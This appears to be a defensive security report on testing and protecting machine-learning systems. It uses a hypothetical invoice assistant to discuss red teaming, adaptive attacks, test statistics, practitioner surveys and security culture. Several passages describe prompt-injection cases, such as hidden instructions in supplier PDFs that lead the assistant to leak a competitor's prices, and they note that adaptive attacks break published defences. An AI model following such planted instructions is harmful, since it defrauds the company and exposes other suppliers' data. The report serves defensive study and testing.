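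Agents in general should have less autonomy where failure would do more harm. A company can set a different level for each of the assistant's tasks. The assistant can read an amount without approval because a mistake is easy to correct, but it should need approval to send money because a payment is hard to undo. In May, the NCSC advised starting small and planning for failure, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In the August post, the NCSC suggests running experiments in office hours at first and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

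The invoice team can roughly estimate when a check is worth its cost. If a fraction *p* of invoices is false, a clerk's check catches a fraction *c* of those, and an invoice is for an amount *a*, then checking it saves *c* × *p* × *a* on average. A check that takes three minutes of a clerk's time might cost £1. If one invoice in 1,000 is false and the clerk catches every false one, checking saves more than it costs for invoices above £1,000. If the clerk catches only half of them out of habit, that threshold rises to £2,000.

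Like Chismon's approach, the rule can treat an action as low-risk when it isn't. He says that researchers still need ways to prove that an action is low-risk, and in the invoice system the risk depends partly on the rule itself. Once fraudsters discover that nobody checks invoices under £1,000, they will send invoices for £990. If one in 100 small invoices is then false, a fully attentive clerk's check is worth its cost for any invoice of £100 or more. The team can delay this by keeping the threshold secret and checking a random share of the invoices below it, and should recalculate the threshold when those checks begin to find more fraud.

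## What can testing before release show?

The account check, the payment limits and the restricted permissions protect the company only if they work as planned. Before release, the team can attack the finished invoice assistant on an isolated copy with no connection to the bank, so that a successful attack does no harm. Such a test can prove that a weakness exists much more easily than it can prove that none remains.

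### Tests, attackers and reviewers

The NCSC recommends automated tests against known attacks, red teaming, and a formal security review before a system goes into production. These three kinds of testing need different inputs and inform different decisions.

| Activity | What it needs | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | A version of the system, a stored set of attacks and a rule for scoring the results | Whether this version has a known weakness, perhaps one that the team had already fixed |
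| Human red teaming | The running system, its design and a harmful outcome for the testers to aim at | Which parts of the system to change |
| Release review | The threat model, the security requirements, all test results and a list of unrepaired weaknesses | Whether to release the system, release it with tighter limits, or wait |

Automated tests are easy to repeat, so the invoice team can run them every month after retraining. The NCSC's 2024 edition lists four open-source options. CleverHans measures how vulnerable a model is to adversarial examples, and Counterfit combines several attack programs in one tool. GARD, an American military research programme, offers tools for testing and improving robustness. AI Verify, from Singapore, checks a model against international principles of AI governance.

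A tool on a list from 2024 may no longer be maintained. The team should check its latest release and, more importantly, which attacks it includes. A clean result from CleverHans, for example, would be no evidence that a system resists prompt injection. Microsoft's red team uses its own tool, PyRIT, to automate parts of its work on generative AI.

Red teaming at the design stage works from diagrams, while on a finished system testers try to cause real harm and can follow up anything odd they notice. The term covers such varied work that a customer learns very little from the statement "we red teamed it". After surveying recent cases and research, Feffer and Sinha (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They accepted that it can be valuable, and offered a bank of questions to help organisations plan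 an exercise.

The NCSC also suggests smaller security reviews during development, for instance in each short work cycle. The last review is different because it can stop the release, so the reviewer needs the authority to do that and should not be someone whose bonus depends on the launch date. The team should also agree on the pass mark before the tests begin, since failures are easy to excuse a week before launch.

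### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose testers send the assistant 300 invoices with hidden instructions and none succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

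The team can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. Whenever a large number of trials are all clean, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

If attacks succeed at the limit of 1 per cent, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one success. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require a success rate of about 0.05 per cent per attempt, and testers would need about 5,840 trials without a successful attack to demonstrate it. As a rule of thumb, they need 58 such trials for every attempt they expect from real attackers.

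The 300 trials also have to be independent. If the testers reworded ten basic tricks 30 times each, their results may provide little more evidence than ten trials would, and ten clean trials only show that the rate is below 26 per cent.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same invoice can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an instruction works one time in five, a tester who tries it once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, while a fraudster who sends it ten times has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is a good reason to estimate failure rates from repeated trials, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft do.

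### Attackers who learn from the defence

Even if a test is large, independent and repeated, its bound applies only to attempts like those the testers made, and a real attacker can make different ones.

Let *s(a)* be the probability that attack *a* succeeds. The test estimates the average of *s(a)* over the testers' attacks, but the fraudster looks for an attack with the highest possible *s(a)*. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always works and the others never do. The average is then 0.1 per cent, and testers who try 300 wordings at random have a 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent, chance of finding none that work. Once the fraudster finds one, he succeeds every time he uses it, so the 1 per cent bound, though correct for the average, does not predict his success rate.

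An attacker can read about the defence, study which attempts failed and change the next one accordingly, rather than searching at random. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, so testers should know how the defences work and receive the result of each attempt in order to reproduce it.

The problem is much smaller for components whose behavior doesn't depend on wording. A reviewer can read the few lines of code behind the account check and work out what it does for every possible account number, so the trials mainly confirm that the engineers connected the check properly.

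### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Many defences for image classifiers did well in their designers' tests but failed when other researchers tested them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Researchers broke more defences in 2018, in the work on obfuscated gradients, and others broke still more in 2020. Defences against backdoors, poisoning and membership inference have a similar history.

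Even careful designers can overestimate a defence. If they build a filter around ten known attacks, they will naturally test it on those ten, and it will do well. Similarly, in adversarial training, models trained on a fixed set of altered pictures soon failed against new alterations. Only training that kept generating new attacks held up.

Researchers working on image models could easily run strong tests, because programs that used little computing power found adversarial examples far better than any person could. Automated attacks on language models have so far been slow and required much more computing power, and skilled people often do better. Many researchers have therefore tested their defences on old collections of attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power.

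Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its maker's rules). Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported success rates near zero.

An ordinary fraudster might not do as well. Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing budgets, as security researchers commonly do, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They accept that filters are still useful against unskilled attackers. All 12 defences tried to make a model resist or recognise hostile text. None restricted an agent's actions through the design of the whole system, as CaMeL does, so designs of that kind need their own tests.

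The result undermines a common sales claim. If a supplier says its filter blocks 99 per cent of a public collection of attacks, the invoice team learns only that the filter stops fraudsters who copy from that collection. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust. The best evidence testers can offer is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed, so a reader needs to know how hard they tried.

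### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from more than 80 red-team operations on over 100 generative AI products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, apps and features made up 45 per cent of the products, models 24 per cent, plugins 16 per cent and copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants) 15 per cent. About three-quarters of the products were therefore systems built around a model.

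This helps to explain their opening advice to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. A model that follows hidden instructions is a nuisance in a program that writes birthday greetings, but it can leak prices if it has access to the supplier register.

Another lesson is that testers can break an AI system without computing gradients, which agrees with what Apruzzese and colleagues concluded about real attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark puts the same questions to many models so that people can compare the scores. It covers only harms that its writers had thought of, while red teams look for unanticipated harms in a particular product.

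"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" recommends automation to cover more ground, but considers human judgement essential. It warns that language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones, and that the work of securing a system is never complete. At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and the product teams repair them. This division lets the testers report a fault without having to find time to fix it, but it works only if the product teams have set aside time for repairs.

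These lessons are the professional judgement of staff who tested their own company's products. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare different ways of red teaming, so the invoice team cannot estimate from their experience how many more weaknesses it would find by following their advice. Their experience is still a better guide than a single case because they tested many different products.

### Do defences work together?

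A finished system usually contains several defences, and testing each one separately may not predict how they behave together. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) investigated this for image classifiers. They started with 35 published techniques for protecting models or making them more private, fair or understandable. Eleven had no public code, four were for tables of data instead of images, and six had bugs that the researchers could not fix. The team fitted 11 of the 14 that worked into a common framework and ran more than 700 combinations. All the runs used the CIFAR-10 photographs and one small neural network.

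Whether two defences worked well together depended partly on when they were applied. Adversarial training and a technique that removes backdoors after training interfered with each other. Adversarial training combined well with a technique that removes suspicious examples before training, and in that combination both defences scored much better on their own measures.

The order in which the researchers applied defences also mattered, sometimes only when another defence was present. They tried removing suspicious examples from the data and adding a watermark, a hidden mark that helps owners prove that a model is theirs. With no other defence, the order made no real difference. Once they added adversarial training or backdoor removal, removing the suspicious examples first generally gave better results. A team that tested its defences only in pairs would have missed this.

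Sharma and colleagues report that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95 per cent of combinations, but they count any change in a score beyond a threshold as interference, even an improvement. The lower threshold was 2 per cent, yet they accepted differences of up to 3 per cent as normal variation between runs when they checked whether they could reproduce published results. Some of the milder interference may therefore be noise.

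The study's assumptions about attackers also came from the defences it tested, so a combination that scored well could still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Its method is a practical way to rule out bad combinations, but the clashes it found may not occur with other data or models.

The invoice team could have a similar problem with much simpler parts. Suppose a filter checks for white text on a white page, and the intake program strips all formatting from PDFs. Each passes its own test. But if the intake program runs first, the filter receives plain text and cannot detect that the instruction was invisible. Only a test of the complete system, with its parts in production order, would reveal the fault.

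### Who should do the testing?

The developers of a defence know better than anyone else where it is likely to be weak. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to attack their own defences by hand, and then to make it easy for other people to try. Others are needed because developers tend to test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the code.

Large companies such as Google and Microsoft can get around this with an in-house red team that is separate from the developers. The team can see the full design and test again after every major change, but it works for the same company as the people who want to launch. The NCSC recognises that many organisations cannot afford a red team, and suggests that they at least regularly think like an attacker. It expects the best results from groups that combine data science, software testing and knowledge of how people will use the product. For the invoice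 assistant, that could mean a data scientist, a software tester and a clerk who knows what a suspicious invoice looks like.

An outside firm is more independent and may have attacked dozens of similar systems. It also starts with less knowledge of the system, so the company should share the design with it in confidence. Otherwise, the firm could spend half its contract working out which model the assistant uses and have less time to test the payment controls.

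Buyers have had little help in judging firms that test AI systems. In August 2026 CREST, a non-profit body that accredits cybersecurity companies, launched an accreditation for those that test generative AI and language-model systems. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that assessors examine a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, governance, quality controls and tools. They also examine how the firm identifies risks specific to AI and what evidence supports its conclusions. The standard covers the whole system, including data sources, memory, tools, and other systems that use the model's outputs.

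Firms must hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or apply for it at the same time. This requirement is sensible because many weaknesses in AI products are ordinary software faults. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* says that firms outside CREST's membership can also apply.

A buyer should check which accreditation a firm has, because CREST opened another one a month earlier for firms that use AI in their own services. A firm that uses AI responsibly to test websites may not know how to attack a language model. Simpson (2026) announced the earlier accreditation on 28 July and said that more than 50 members had already begun the process. Singapore planned its own scheme for the third quarter of 2026. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the AI Verify Foundation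 would run it to help companies hire outside testers.

CREST's accreditation is too new for anyone to know whether accredited firms find more weaknesses than others. The praise in both news reports comes from CREST and two of its member companies, one of which intends to apply. The accreditation also covers the testing firm, not the product it tests. If an accredited firm spends two days on a system and finds nothing, the buyer still has to ask what work it did.

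### What should a test report contain?

A reader who wants to judge a clean result needs enough detail to see how it could be wrong. The report on the invoice assistant should include:

- the exact version of the model, instructions, permissions and controls, and anything that the team has changed since the test
- what the testers knew and could reach, whether they received feedback from failed attempts, and how much time and computing power they used
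- the number of attempts, the number of distinct methods behind them, and how often the testers repeated each attack
- the rule for counting a success, and whether a person checked the scoring
- every success, its cause, and whether the team has repaired and retested it
- how many genuine invoices the defences blocked
- which parts and threats nobody tested
- who did the testing and who paid for it

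Testers often use another model to score whether an attack has worked. Nasr and colleagues warn that these model judges are unreliable, since an input can fool the judge as well as the system under test. In a payment system, testers can avoid much of this problem by checking where the money would have gone.

The report should also cover every run. If attacks have a true success rate of 1 per cent, a test of 300 attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of recording no successes. A team that repeats the whole test ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one such result, and reporting only that run would make the system look more secure than it is.

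Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding by its system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. An entry for an early version of the assistant (the system) might say that a registered supplier (the actor) hid an instruction in a PDF (the technique) and obtained a competitor's prices (the impact), because the assistant could look up any supplier and write its own emails (the weakness). Developers could restrict which suppliers the assistant can look up or what it can write in emails, and neither repair depends on recognising the supplier's exact wording.

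### A release criterion for the invoice assistant

The team could adopt this criterion:

"The company shall release the assistant only after two testers who did not build it have attacked the complete system for ten working days. The testers shall have the full design, the parent model and the result of every attempt. If they get the system to pay an account outside the supplier register or disclose one supplier's data to another, the team shall repair the system and restart the ten days."

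The pre-release test counts only harmful outcomes, not cases where the model was manipulated but no harm followed. If the model follows a hidden instruction but the payment tool rejects the proposal, the system passes, although the testers should still report what happened. The testers use a stand-in for the bank. A manager outside the project confirms the result and can refuse the release.

The criterion does not cover registered suppliers who overcharge or fraudsters who reword invoices to lower their fraud score, so those threats need their own criteria. The choice of ten days is also a matter of judgement. If a tester costs £800 a day, each round costs £16,000. On the earlier invented estimates, injected instructions cost the company either £40,000 or £8,000 a year. At the lower estimate, the test would take two years to pay for itself, even if the resulting repairs prevented all of this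 loss. A smaller company might reasonably choose three days, but a clean result would then be weaker evidence that the system is secure.

The NCSC advises teams to test each updated model as thoroughly as the original, which would cost the company £16,000 a month if it retrains monthly. At that price it would probably do better to stop retraining. It would be cheaper to run the stored attacks every month and repeat the ten days of testing only when the team changes the parent model, the instructions, the permissions or the tools. This falls short of the NCSC's advice, but it is easier to defend here because the account check, the fixed replies and the limits on lookups enforce the criterion, and retraining does not change them. The same argument would not work for the fraud score, which can change with every retraining.

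## What do the people who build these systems know about security?

The company won't pay for ten days of attacks on the invoice assistant unless someone there knows that such attacks exist. The NCSC warns that many practitioners do not know their algorithms' vulnerabilities or lack the tools to assess them. It cites one survey for this warning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. The same group's larger survey, on outsiders' access, followed a year later.

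The NCSC attributes the survey to Cornell University, although the researchers worked at European institutions. More importantly, the survey supports only part of the claim. About 29 per cent of respondents said they knew about attacks on ML, compared with 82 per cent who said they knew ML itself. But nobody tested their knowledge, and the paper contains no data on whether they had tools for finding vulnerabilities. The evidence on tools comes from other studies.

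### Five studies from 2020 to 2023

The main studies appeared before AI agents were common, and mostly before companies began building products on language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with an ML developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though in small firms one person sometimes did both jobs. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) draws on an online survey run in the second half of 2020.

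Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked people at European start-ups to draw their ML workflow and mark where an attacker might strike. The paper dates the interviews to 2019, but the researchers say they met participants online because of COVID-19, so the interviews probably took place in 2020. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed data scientists and engineers they found through the freelancing website Upwork.

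| Study | Who took part | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, 18 with more than 1,000 employees | Whether the organisation had working knowledge of ML attacks | 5 did |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners, mostly in Europe | Whether they had heard of four attacks, each with a short description | 24% had heard of none |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at firms with fewer than 200 employees | How familiar they were with a list of attacks | They knew few of them well |
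| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries | Whether they considered themselves knowledgeable about ML attacks | 28.7% did |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners on five continents | Whether they knew of ML attacks, and what they understood by them | Nearly half did not know of them |

In interviews by Mink and colleagues, only one participant had any defence against ML attacks. The remedy depends on the reason for the lack of defences. A course can help someone who has never heard of poisoning, but it does little for someone whose manager will not allow a week for testing.

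### People who do not know the attacks

The figures in the table are the most direct evidence of ignorance, and formal education seems to have done little to reduce it. Only 30 per cent of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents had learned about ML security or privacy at university, while about 70 per cent mentioned practice or private study. Awareness did not depend on academic degree, though it rose moderately with years of experience in ML (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect). Three of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had taken university courses that covered ML attacks. All three could name a threat to real systems, but none could describe a specific defence.

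People who misunderstand an attack can be in as much danger as people who have never heard of it. One participant's company let customers query its models over the internet. He had heard of adversarial examples but was not very worried, because he believed an attacker would have to break into the company's back end to use them. In fact, an attacker could submit them as ordinary queries. Bieringer and colleagues found similar confusion when they asked about backdoors. One participant thought the term referred to malicious Python modules. These are a real danger, but his interpretation would lead him to check his software libraries and ignore his training data.

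People who know about ML attacks also seem to do more to protect against them. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, the 40 respondents who said they knew about these attacks were more worried about them than the other 99, and reported more protective measures. The survey cannot show whether the knowledge came first. Learning about attacks may have worried people, or worried people may have looked for information, and companies that already take security seriously may hire people who know about it.

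Most practitioners already agree that security matters, so telling them this is unlikely to be enough. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 65 per cent called securing ML models important or very important, but they knew hardly more about it than the rest (a correlation of 0.07).

### Tools that few people know or can use

Kumar and colleagues report that 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. This is the best-known figure on tools, but it is uncertain because the paper reports it inconsistently. Elsewhere the paper puts it at 25 of 28, and a table lists the same 22 as organisations that answered "no" when asked whether they secure their ML systems today. That is a different question, because an organisation could own suitable tools and not use them.

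Some tools for testing models against attacks did exist, and the paper names three, including CleverHans. When Boenisch and colleagues asked about eight security and privacy libraries, CleverHans among them, very few respondents had used any, and only one library was familiar to about half of them. The participants in Mink and colleagues' study knew of no ready-made defences. Several said they would look for them in the libraries and cloud platforms they already used. Those who had tried to reproduce methods from research papers found it difficult. A defence built into the software these practitioners already use would probably help them more than another research toolkit.

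The clearest example of missing tools is a team that had the motivation and time to look for faults but lacked a method. Its leader invited colleagues to give a new model any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. Tests like this can reveal how a model handles strange inputs, but they are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that an attacker would use.

### Somebody else's job

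Four of the 15 people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed passed responsibility for dealing with ML attacks to someone else, such as another team or the client. In the study by Mink and colleagues, participants variously said that the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company was responsible. Only one participant worked somewhere with a team dedicated to such attacks. Boenisch and colleagues found that most workplaces had somebody in charge of model security, but that some companies of every size had nobody.

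Divided work makes the gap hard to notice. Suppose one group at the invoice company collects emails, a second trains the model and a third runs it. The second group assumes the emails are safe because they come from an internal server. The first group has checked them for viruses, but that check doesn't detect false labels. A backdoor that enters with the data will appear only after release, when the third group doesn't know how the training examples were chosen. Mink and colleagues describe this kind of isolation among their participants. One data scientist did not know whether the engineers who supplied the data took security precautions, and one engineer knew little about the models that used the data.

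Many security analysts told Kumar and colleagues that they expected the algorithms in popular frameworks such as TensorFlow to be secure against ML attacks already, presumably because large companies publish the frameworks. Customers of commercial ML services expected the provider to protect against these attacks. The international guidelines of 2023 support that expectation, but a provider cannot check the labels that a customer's clerks add each month, so the customer still needs someone to check them.

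### Attacks that seem unlikely

Some practitioners know about the attacks but think they have little to fear. About half of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17 per cent thought it likely or very likely. Seven of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability.

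Grosse and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. This reason can be sound. One respondent's company trained its models on clinical studies that it ran itself, and an outsider would find those much harder to tamper with than a public collection of invoices. Other reasons were mistaken. In five replies, people dismissed evasion because of the quality of the training data, but an evasion attack does not alter the training data.

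Practitioners may be right that attacks designed specifically for ML are rare, and incident records also suggest this, but their own experience is weak evidence for it. One participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study said that poisoning was not really a concern because his company had not observed much of it. None of Mink and colleagues' interviewees monitored their models for attacks, so most would have had trouble noticing one.

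Practitioners who notice something wrong often cannot tell what it was. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3 per cent of respondents said that someone had circumvented an AI system at their workplace. When the researchers read the descriptions, they could identify only five as ML attacks, or 3.6 per cent of the whole sample. Two were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In a more convincing case, a company's partner had employees label training data, and they stalled or sabotaged the work because they felt threatened by automation.

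### Rewards for accuracy and speed

All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of AI systems was important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 14 start-up employees who completed a questionnaire for Bieringer and colleagues, 13 named performance as one of their company's goals for ML and six named security.

Participants in Mink and colleagues' study described how such priorities affect their daily work. One said that projects were too short to leave time or energy for developing defences. Another, who worked on economic predictions, thought the security staff should adapt to the model because a bank loses money when accuracy falls. A defence contractor who took ML attacks seriously estimated that adequate protection would require three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Some of these may be sensible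 business decisions, since defences such as adversarial training reduce accuracy. One participant said his customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat could make the whole project collapse, but a company that has never assessed the threat can't make that comparison.

None of the studies can show how much each explanation contributes. Mink and colleagues wanted to discover which obstacles exist, so they deliberately did not count how common each one was. The explanations also overlap. One participant gave his lack of time to read research papers as a reason for knowing so little about the attacks. A course would not help him much unless his employer also gave him time to attend it.

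### Users who don't think of themselves as developers

The NCSC points out that people who build models with low-code tools still use algorithms with the same vulnerabilities as any others. An accountant at the invoice company could upload last year's payments to such a tool, press "train" and share the resulting fraud detector with a colleague. She would then have chosen the training data and decided who can query the model, perhaps without realising that both choices affect security.

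The closest evidence comes from Boenisch and colleagues, who classified people by their tasks because they expected some to deny being developers. Those who designed their own models or wrote ML tools scored significantly higher on awareness than the rest, who did work such as applying existing libraries or analysing data. The difference may well be larger for the accountant, because even the lower-scoring group worked with ML, and the researchers had found them largely through online ML groups.

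Surveys about machine learning security probably miss some of the people who know least about it. Nine people whom Grosse and colleagues contacted declined after looking at the questionnaire, because they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. Among those who replied, the researchers found no significant difference in concern between technical and non-technical roles, but they warn that their test may have been too weak to detect one.

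### How far can the answers be trusted?

People with an interest in security are more likely to answer questions about it. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 94 completed it, and the researchers then removed 11 students. Participants were unpaid, and the introduction stated that the survey was about security and privacy awareness. Awareness among practitioners was therefore probably lower than in the sample. Mink and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving security out of their advertisement and paying $89 for each interview, but their sample included freelancers, who may work under different conditions from permanent staff. Large companies are also hard to study. Two multinationals refused to take part in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues after assessing the risk.

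All five studies rely on what people told the researchers, who did not inspect the systems themselves. To check for careless answers, Grosse and colleagues made up a meaningless threat, in which altered training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, which is reassuring, but some still reported high concern about it.

The answers may also understate how well protected some systems are. Several of the start-up employees had people check the data or retrained their models regularly to improve results. Both practices can make an attack harder, but the employees did not think of them as security measures. Other answers may overstate protection, because nine of the 15 believed they already had techniques that worked as defences, and Bieringer and colleagues did not test whether those techniques worked.

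The studies also define their terms differently. Grosse and colleagues counted it as an evasion attack when job seekers spammed a recruitment system to learn what it rewards, but another researcher might call that ordinary behaviour by applicants. Boenisch and colleagues describe awareness as relatively low, partly because of a median score of 0.39. But they set 0 as the lowest result in their own sample and 1 as the highest, so the median shows only where the middle respondent stood between the least and most aware people in the survey. The same median would mean something quite different in a group of experts. The 24 per cent of respondents who had heard of none of the attacks are better evidence of low awareness.

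### Has awareness risen since?

These studies do not show whether awareness has risen, because their samples cannot be compared. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes practitioners' awareness as generally low, but it relies on earlier work, including the survey that Boenisch and colleagues ran in 2020.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) collected new answers from only 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They recruited participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network, so some of the answers may be several years old. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in ML projects. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the share among all such professionals could be from about 15 to 72 per cent.

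The researchers also tested whether people's backgrounds were linked to their concern about ML attacks. Education and work experience in security were both linked to greater concern, while a background in ML showed no clear link. This fits the idea that learning more ML does not by itself make people think about attackers. But the researchers ran six such tests, and if they had applied the usual strict correction for multiple tests, only a link with privacy would have remained. The text and the table appear to disagree on whether that link involves education or work experience.

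The study compared professionals with 15 students, recruited as enthusiasts for security or hacking contests. The students tried two puzzles about manipulating a model's training data, and afterwards more of them than before disagreed with the statement that ML and security are unrelated. The puzzles may be a good way to teach, but the two groups answered different questions, so the study cannot show which knows more.

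To detect a change, researchers would have to ask similar people the same questions at least twice. If the share of practitioners who know about ML attacks rose from 25 to 35 per cent, researchers would need about 330 randomly chosen people in each round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level. That is more than twice as many people as in the largest of these surveys. They would also have to decide how to handle prompt injection, which none of the five earlier studies lists as an attack. A developer who has learned about prompt injection since 2023 but has never heard of poisoning would count as unaware under the old questions.

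## How does an organisation build a security culture around machine learning?

An organisation's security culture is the set of shared habits, incentives and expectations that determine how people treat security in daily work. It largely determines whether they act on what they know about attacks.

The NCSC published six principles for cyber security culture in June 2025, based on research with government and industry. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC releases principles for strengthening organisational cybersecurity culture*, the first presents security as supporting an organisation's goals, and the second calls for enough trust and openness for people to discuss security problems. The other four cover social norms, leadership, rules and adapting to change. In the NCSC's *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025), leaders set an example by behaving securely, and staff from across the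 business help write the rules.

The NCSC's *Growing positive security cultures* (2025) includes scenarios in which a work culture leads to a poor outcome. The guidance is for organisations of every size and kind, so an ML team has to work out how it applies to labels, models and retraining. In *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, Kate R (2025) asks leaders how they can use their influence to shape culture. Leaders could respond with words alone, so it helps to turn the principles into practices that other people can check.

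### Practices that leave a record

The company building the invoice assistant could commit to these eight:

| Practice | At the invoice company | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders will delay a release | The finance director moves the launch if testers obtain a competitor's prices | Postponed launches, and objections that a manager overruled |
| Security has its own time | Each developer spends one day in ten on it | Hours planned and hours worked |
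| Every asset has a named owner | One person answers for the supplier register, another for the training file | A current name and a deputy for each |
| Specialists review designs together | A data scientist, a security engineer and a clerk discuss each new permission or data source | Who attended, and what they changed |
| Reviews fit the normal work cycle | The team spends 30 minutes on security every fortnight | Cycles without a review |
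| The team holds exercises | Once a quarter it switches the assistant off and handles invoices by hand | Minutes needed to stop payments |
| People can report mistakes without blame | A clerk who approves a false invoice says so the same day | Time between the mistake and the report |
| Teams share what they learn | After an incident, every team that uses models gets a two-page account | Repairs that other teams made as a result |

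Delaying a release for security reasons is the hardest of these signs to fake, because it costs money. If no launch has ever slipped for this reason, the reviewers may have found nothing serious, or they may have learned that objecting is useless. The record of overruled objections helps to show which explanation is right.

Reporting without blame covers honest mistakes, but it wouldn't protect a labeller who sabotages the training data. Naming an owner doesn't move final responsibility onto an engineer, since the NCSC's *Cyber Security Board Toolkit* says the board stays accountable for cyber risk, even when a company outsources the work.

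### Eight roles and four stages

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in more detail. MLOps is the practice of building, releasing and running models through repeatable, largely automated steps, and SecMLOps adds security work to each step. The framework has eight roles. Seven are jobs that many companies already have, from the business stakeholder who commissions a system to the engineers who run it. The eighth, the SecMLOps engineer, assesses security, monitors the system and leads the response to incidents.

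| Stage | Who leads | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | Business stakeholder, with security experts | List the assets, model the threats, write requirements and policies |
| Design | Solution architect | Choose a model, data sources and technology that fit the policies |
| Development | Data engineer, data scientist and software engineer, coordinated by the MLOps engineer | Protect incoming data, then train and validate the model under restricted access |
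| Deployment | MLOps engineer and SecMLOps engineer | Test robustness, watch for attacks, handle incidents, update the system |

In the framework's worked example, the data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must both approve every new version of the model. This is a good rule for the invoice assistant, because the data scientist cares mainly about accuracy and the engineer about attacks. With monthly retraining, they would make 12 joint decisions a year, which is few enough to consider each one carefully.

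A company shouldn't copy the framework word for word, because its summary of roles conflicts with the main text. The summary assigns knowledge of adversarial ML to the data engineer and secure handling of incoming data to the data scientist, while the main text does roughly the reverse. A training plan based on the summary would teach both people the wrong skills. Zhang and colleagues also accept that eight roles may overwhelm a small organisation, and that merging them weakens the separation of duties. A team of three could still have one person train a model and another approve it.

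The worked example is a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars. The researchers analysed it with STRIDE, chose ten controls, and then tested a package of four published defences. The package mixed patches of different training pictures together, stopped training early, used adversarial training, and transferred what one model had learned to another. They trained the detector on 2,975 street photographs and tested it on 500. These are the average percentages of pedestrians it missed, in the standard test setting:

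| Attack | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| One-step gradient attack | 35.6 | 14.9 |
| Two gradient attacks combined | 61.4 | 22.8 |

The defences helped a great deal under attack but reduced performance by 1.5 percentage points when there was no attack. They also raised the average time per picture from 39 to 47 milliseconds. Early stopping and adversarial training alone sometimes worked as well as the full set of defences, or better.

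Zhang and colleagues compared a model that had the four defences with one that didn't, which doesn't test the organisational part of the framework. An engineer working alone could have installed the same defences. To learn whether the eight roles help, the study would have had to compare teams that used them with teams that didn't.

### One late request, handled by two teams

Suppose that three weeks before the launch, the finance department asks for one more feature. It wants the assistant to update the supplier register whenever someone requests a change by email. Suppliers change their bank accounts about 60 times a month, and each change takes a clerk ten minutes.

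Granting this minor-sounding request would defeat the account check, because a fraudster could email a change of account in a supplier's name and then send an invoice that matched the register.

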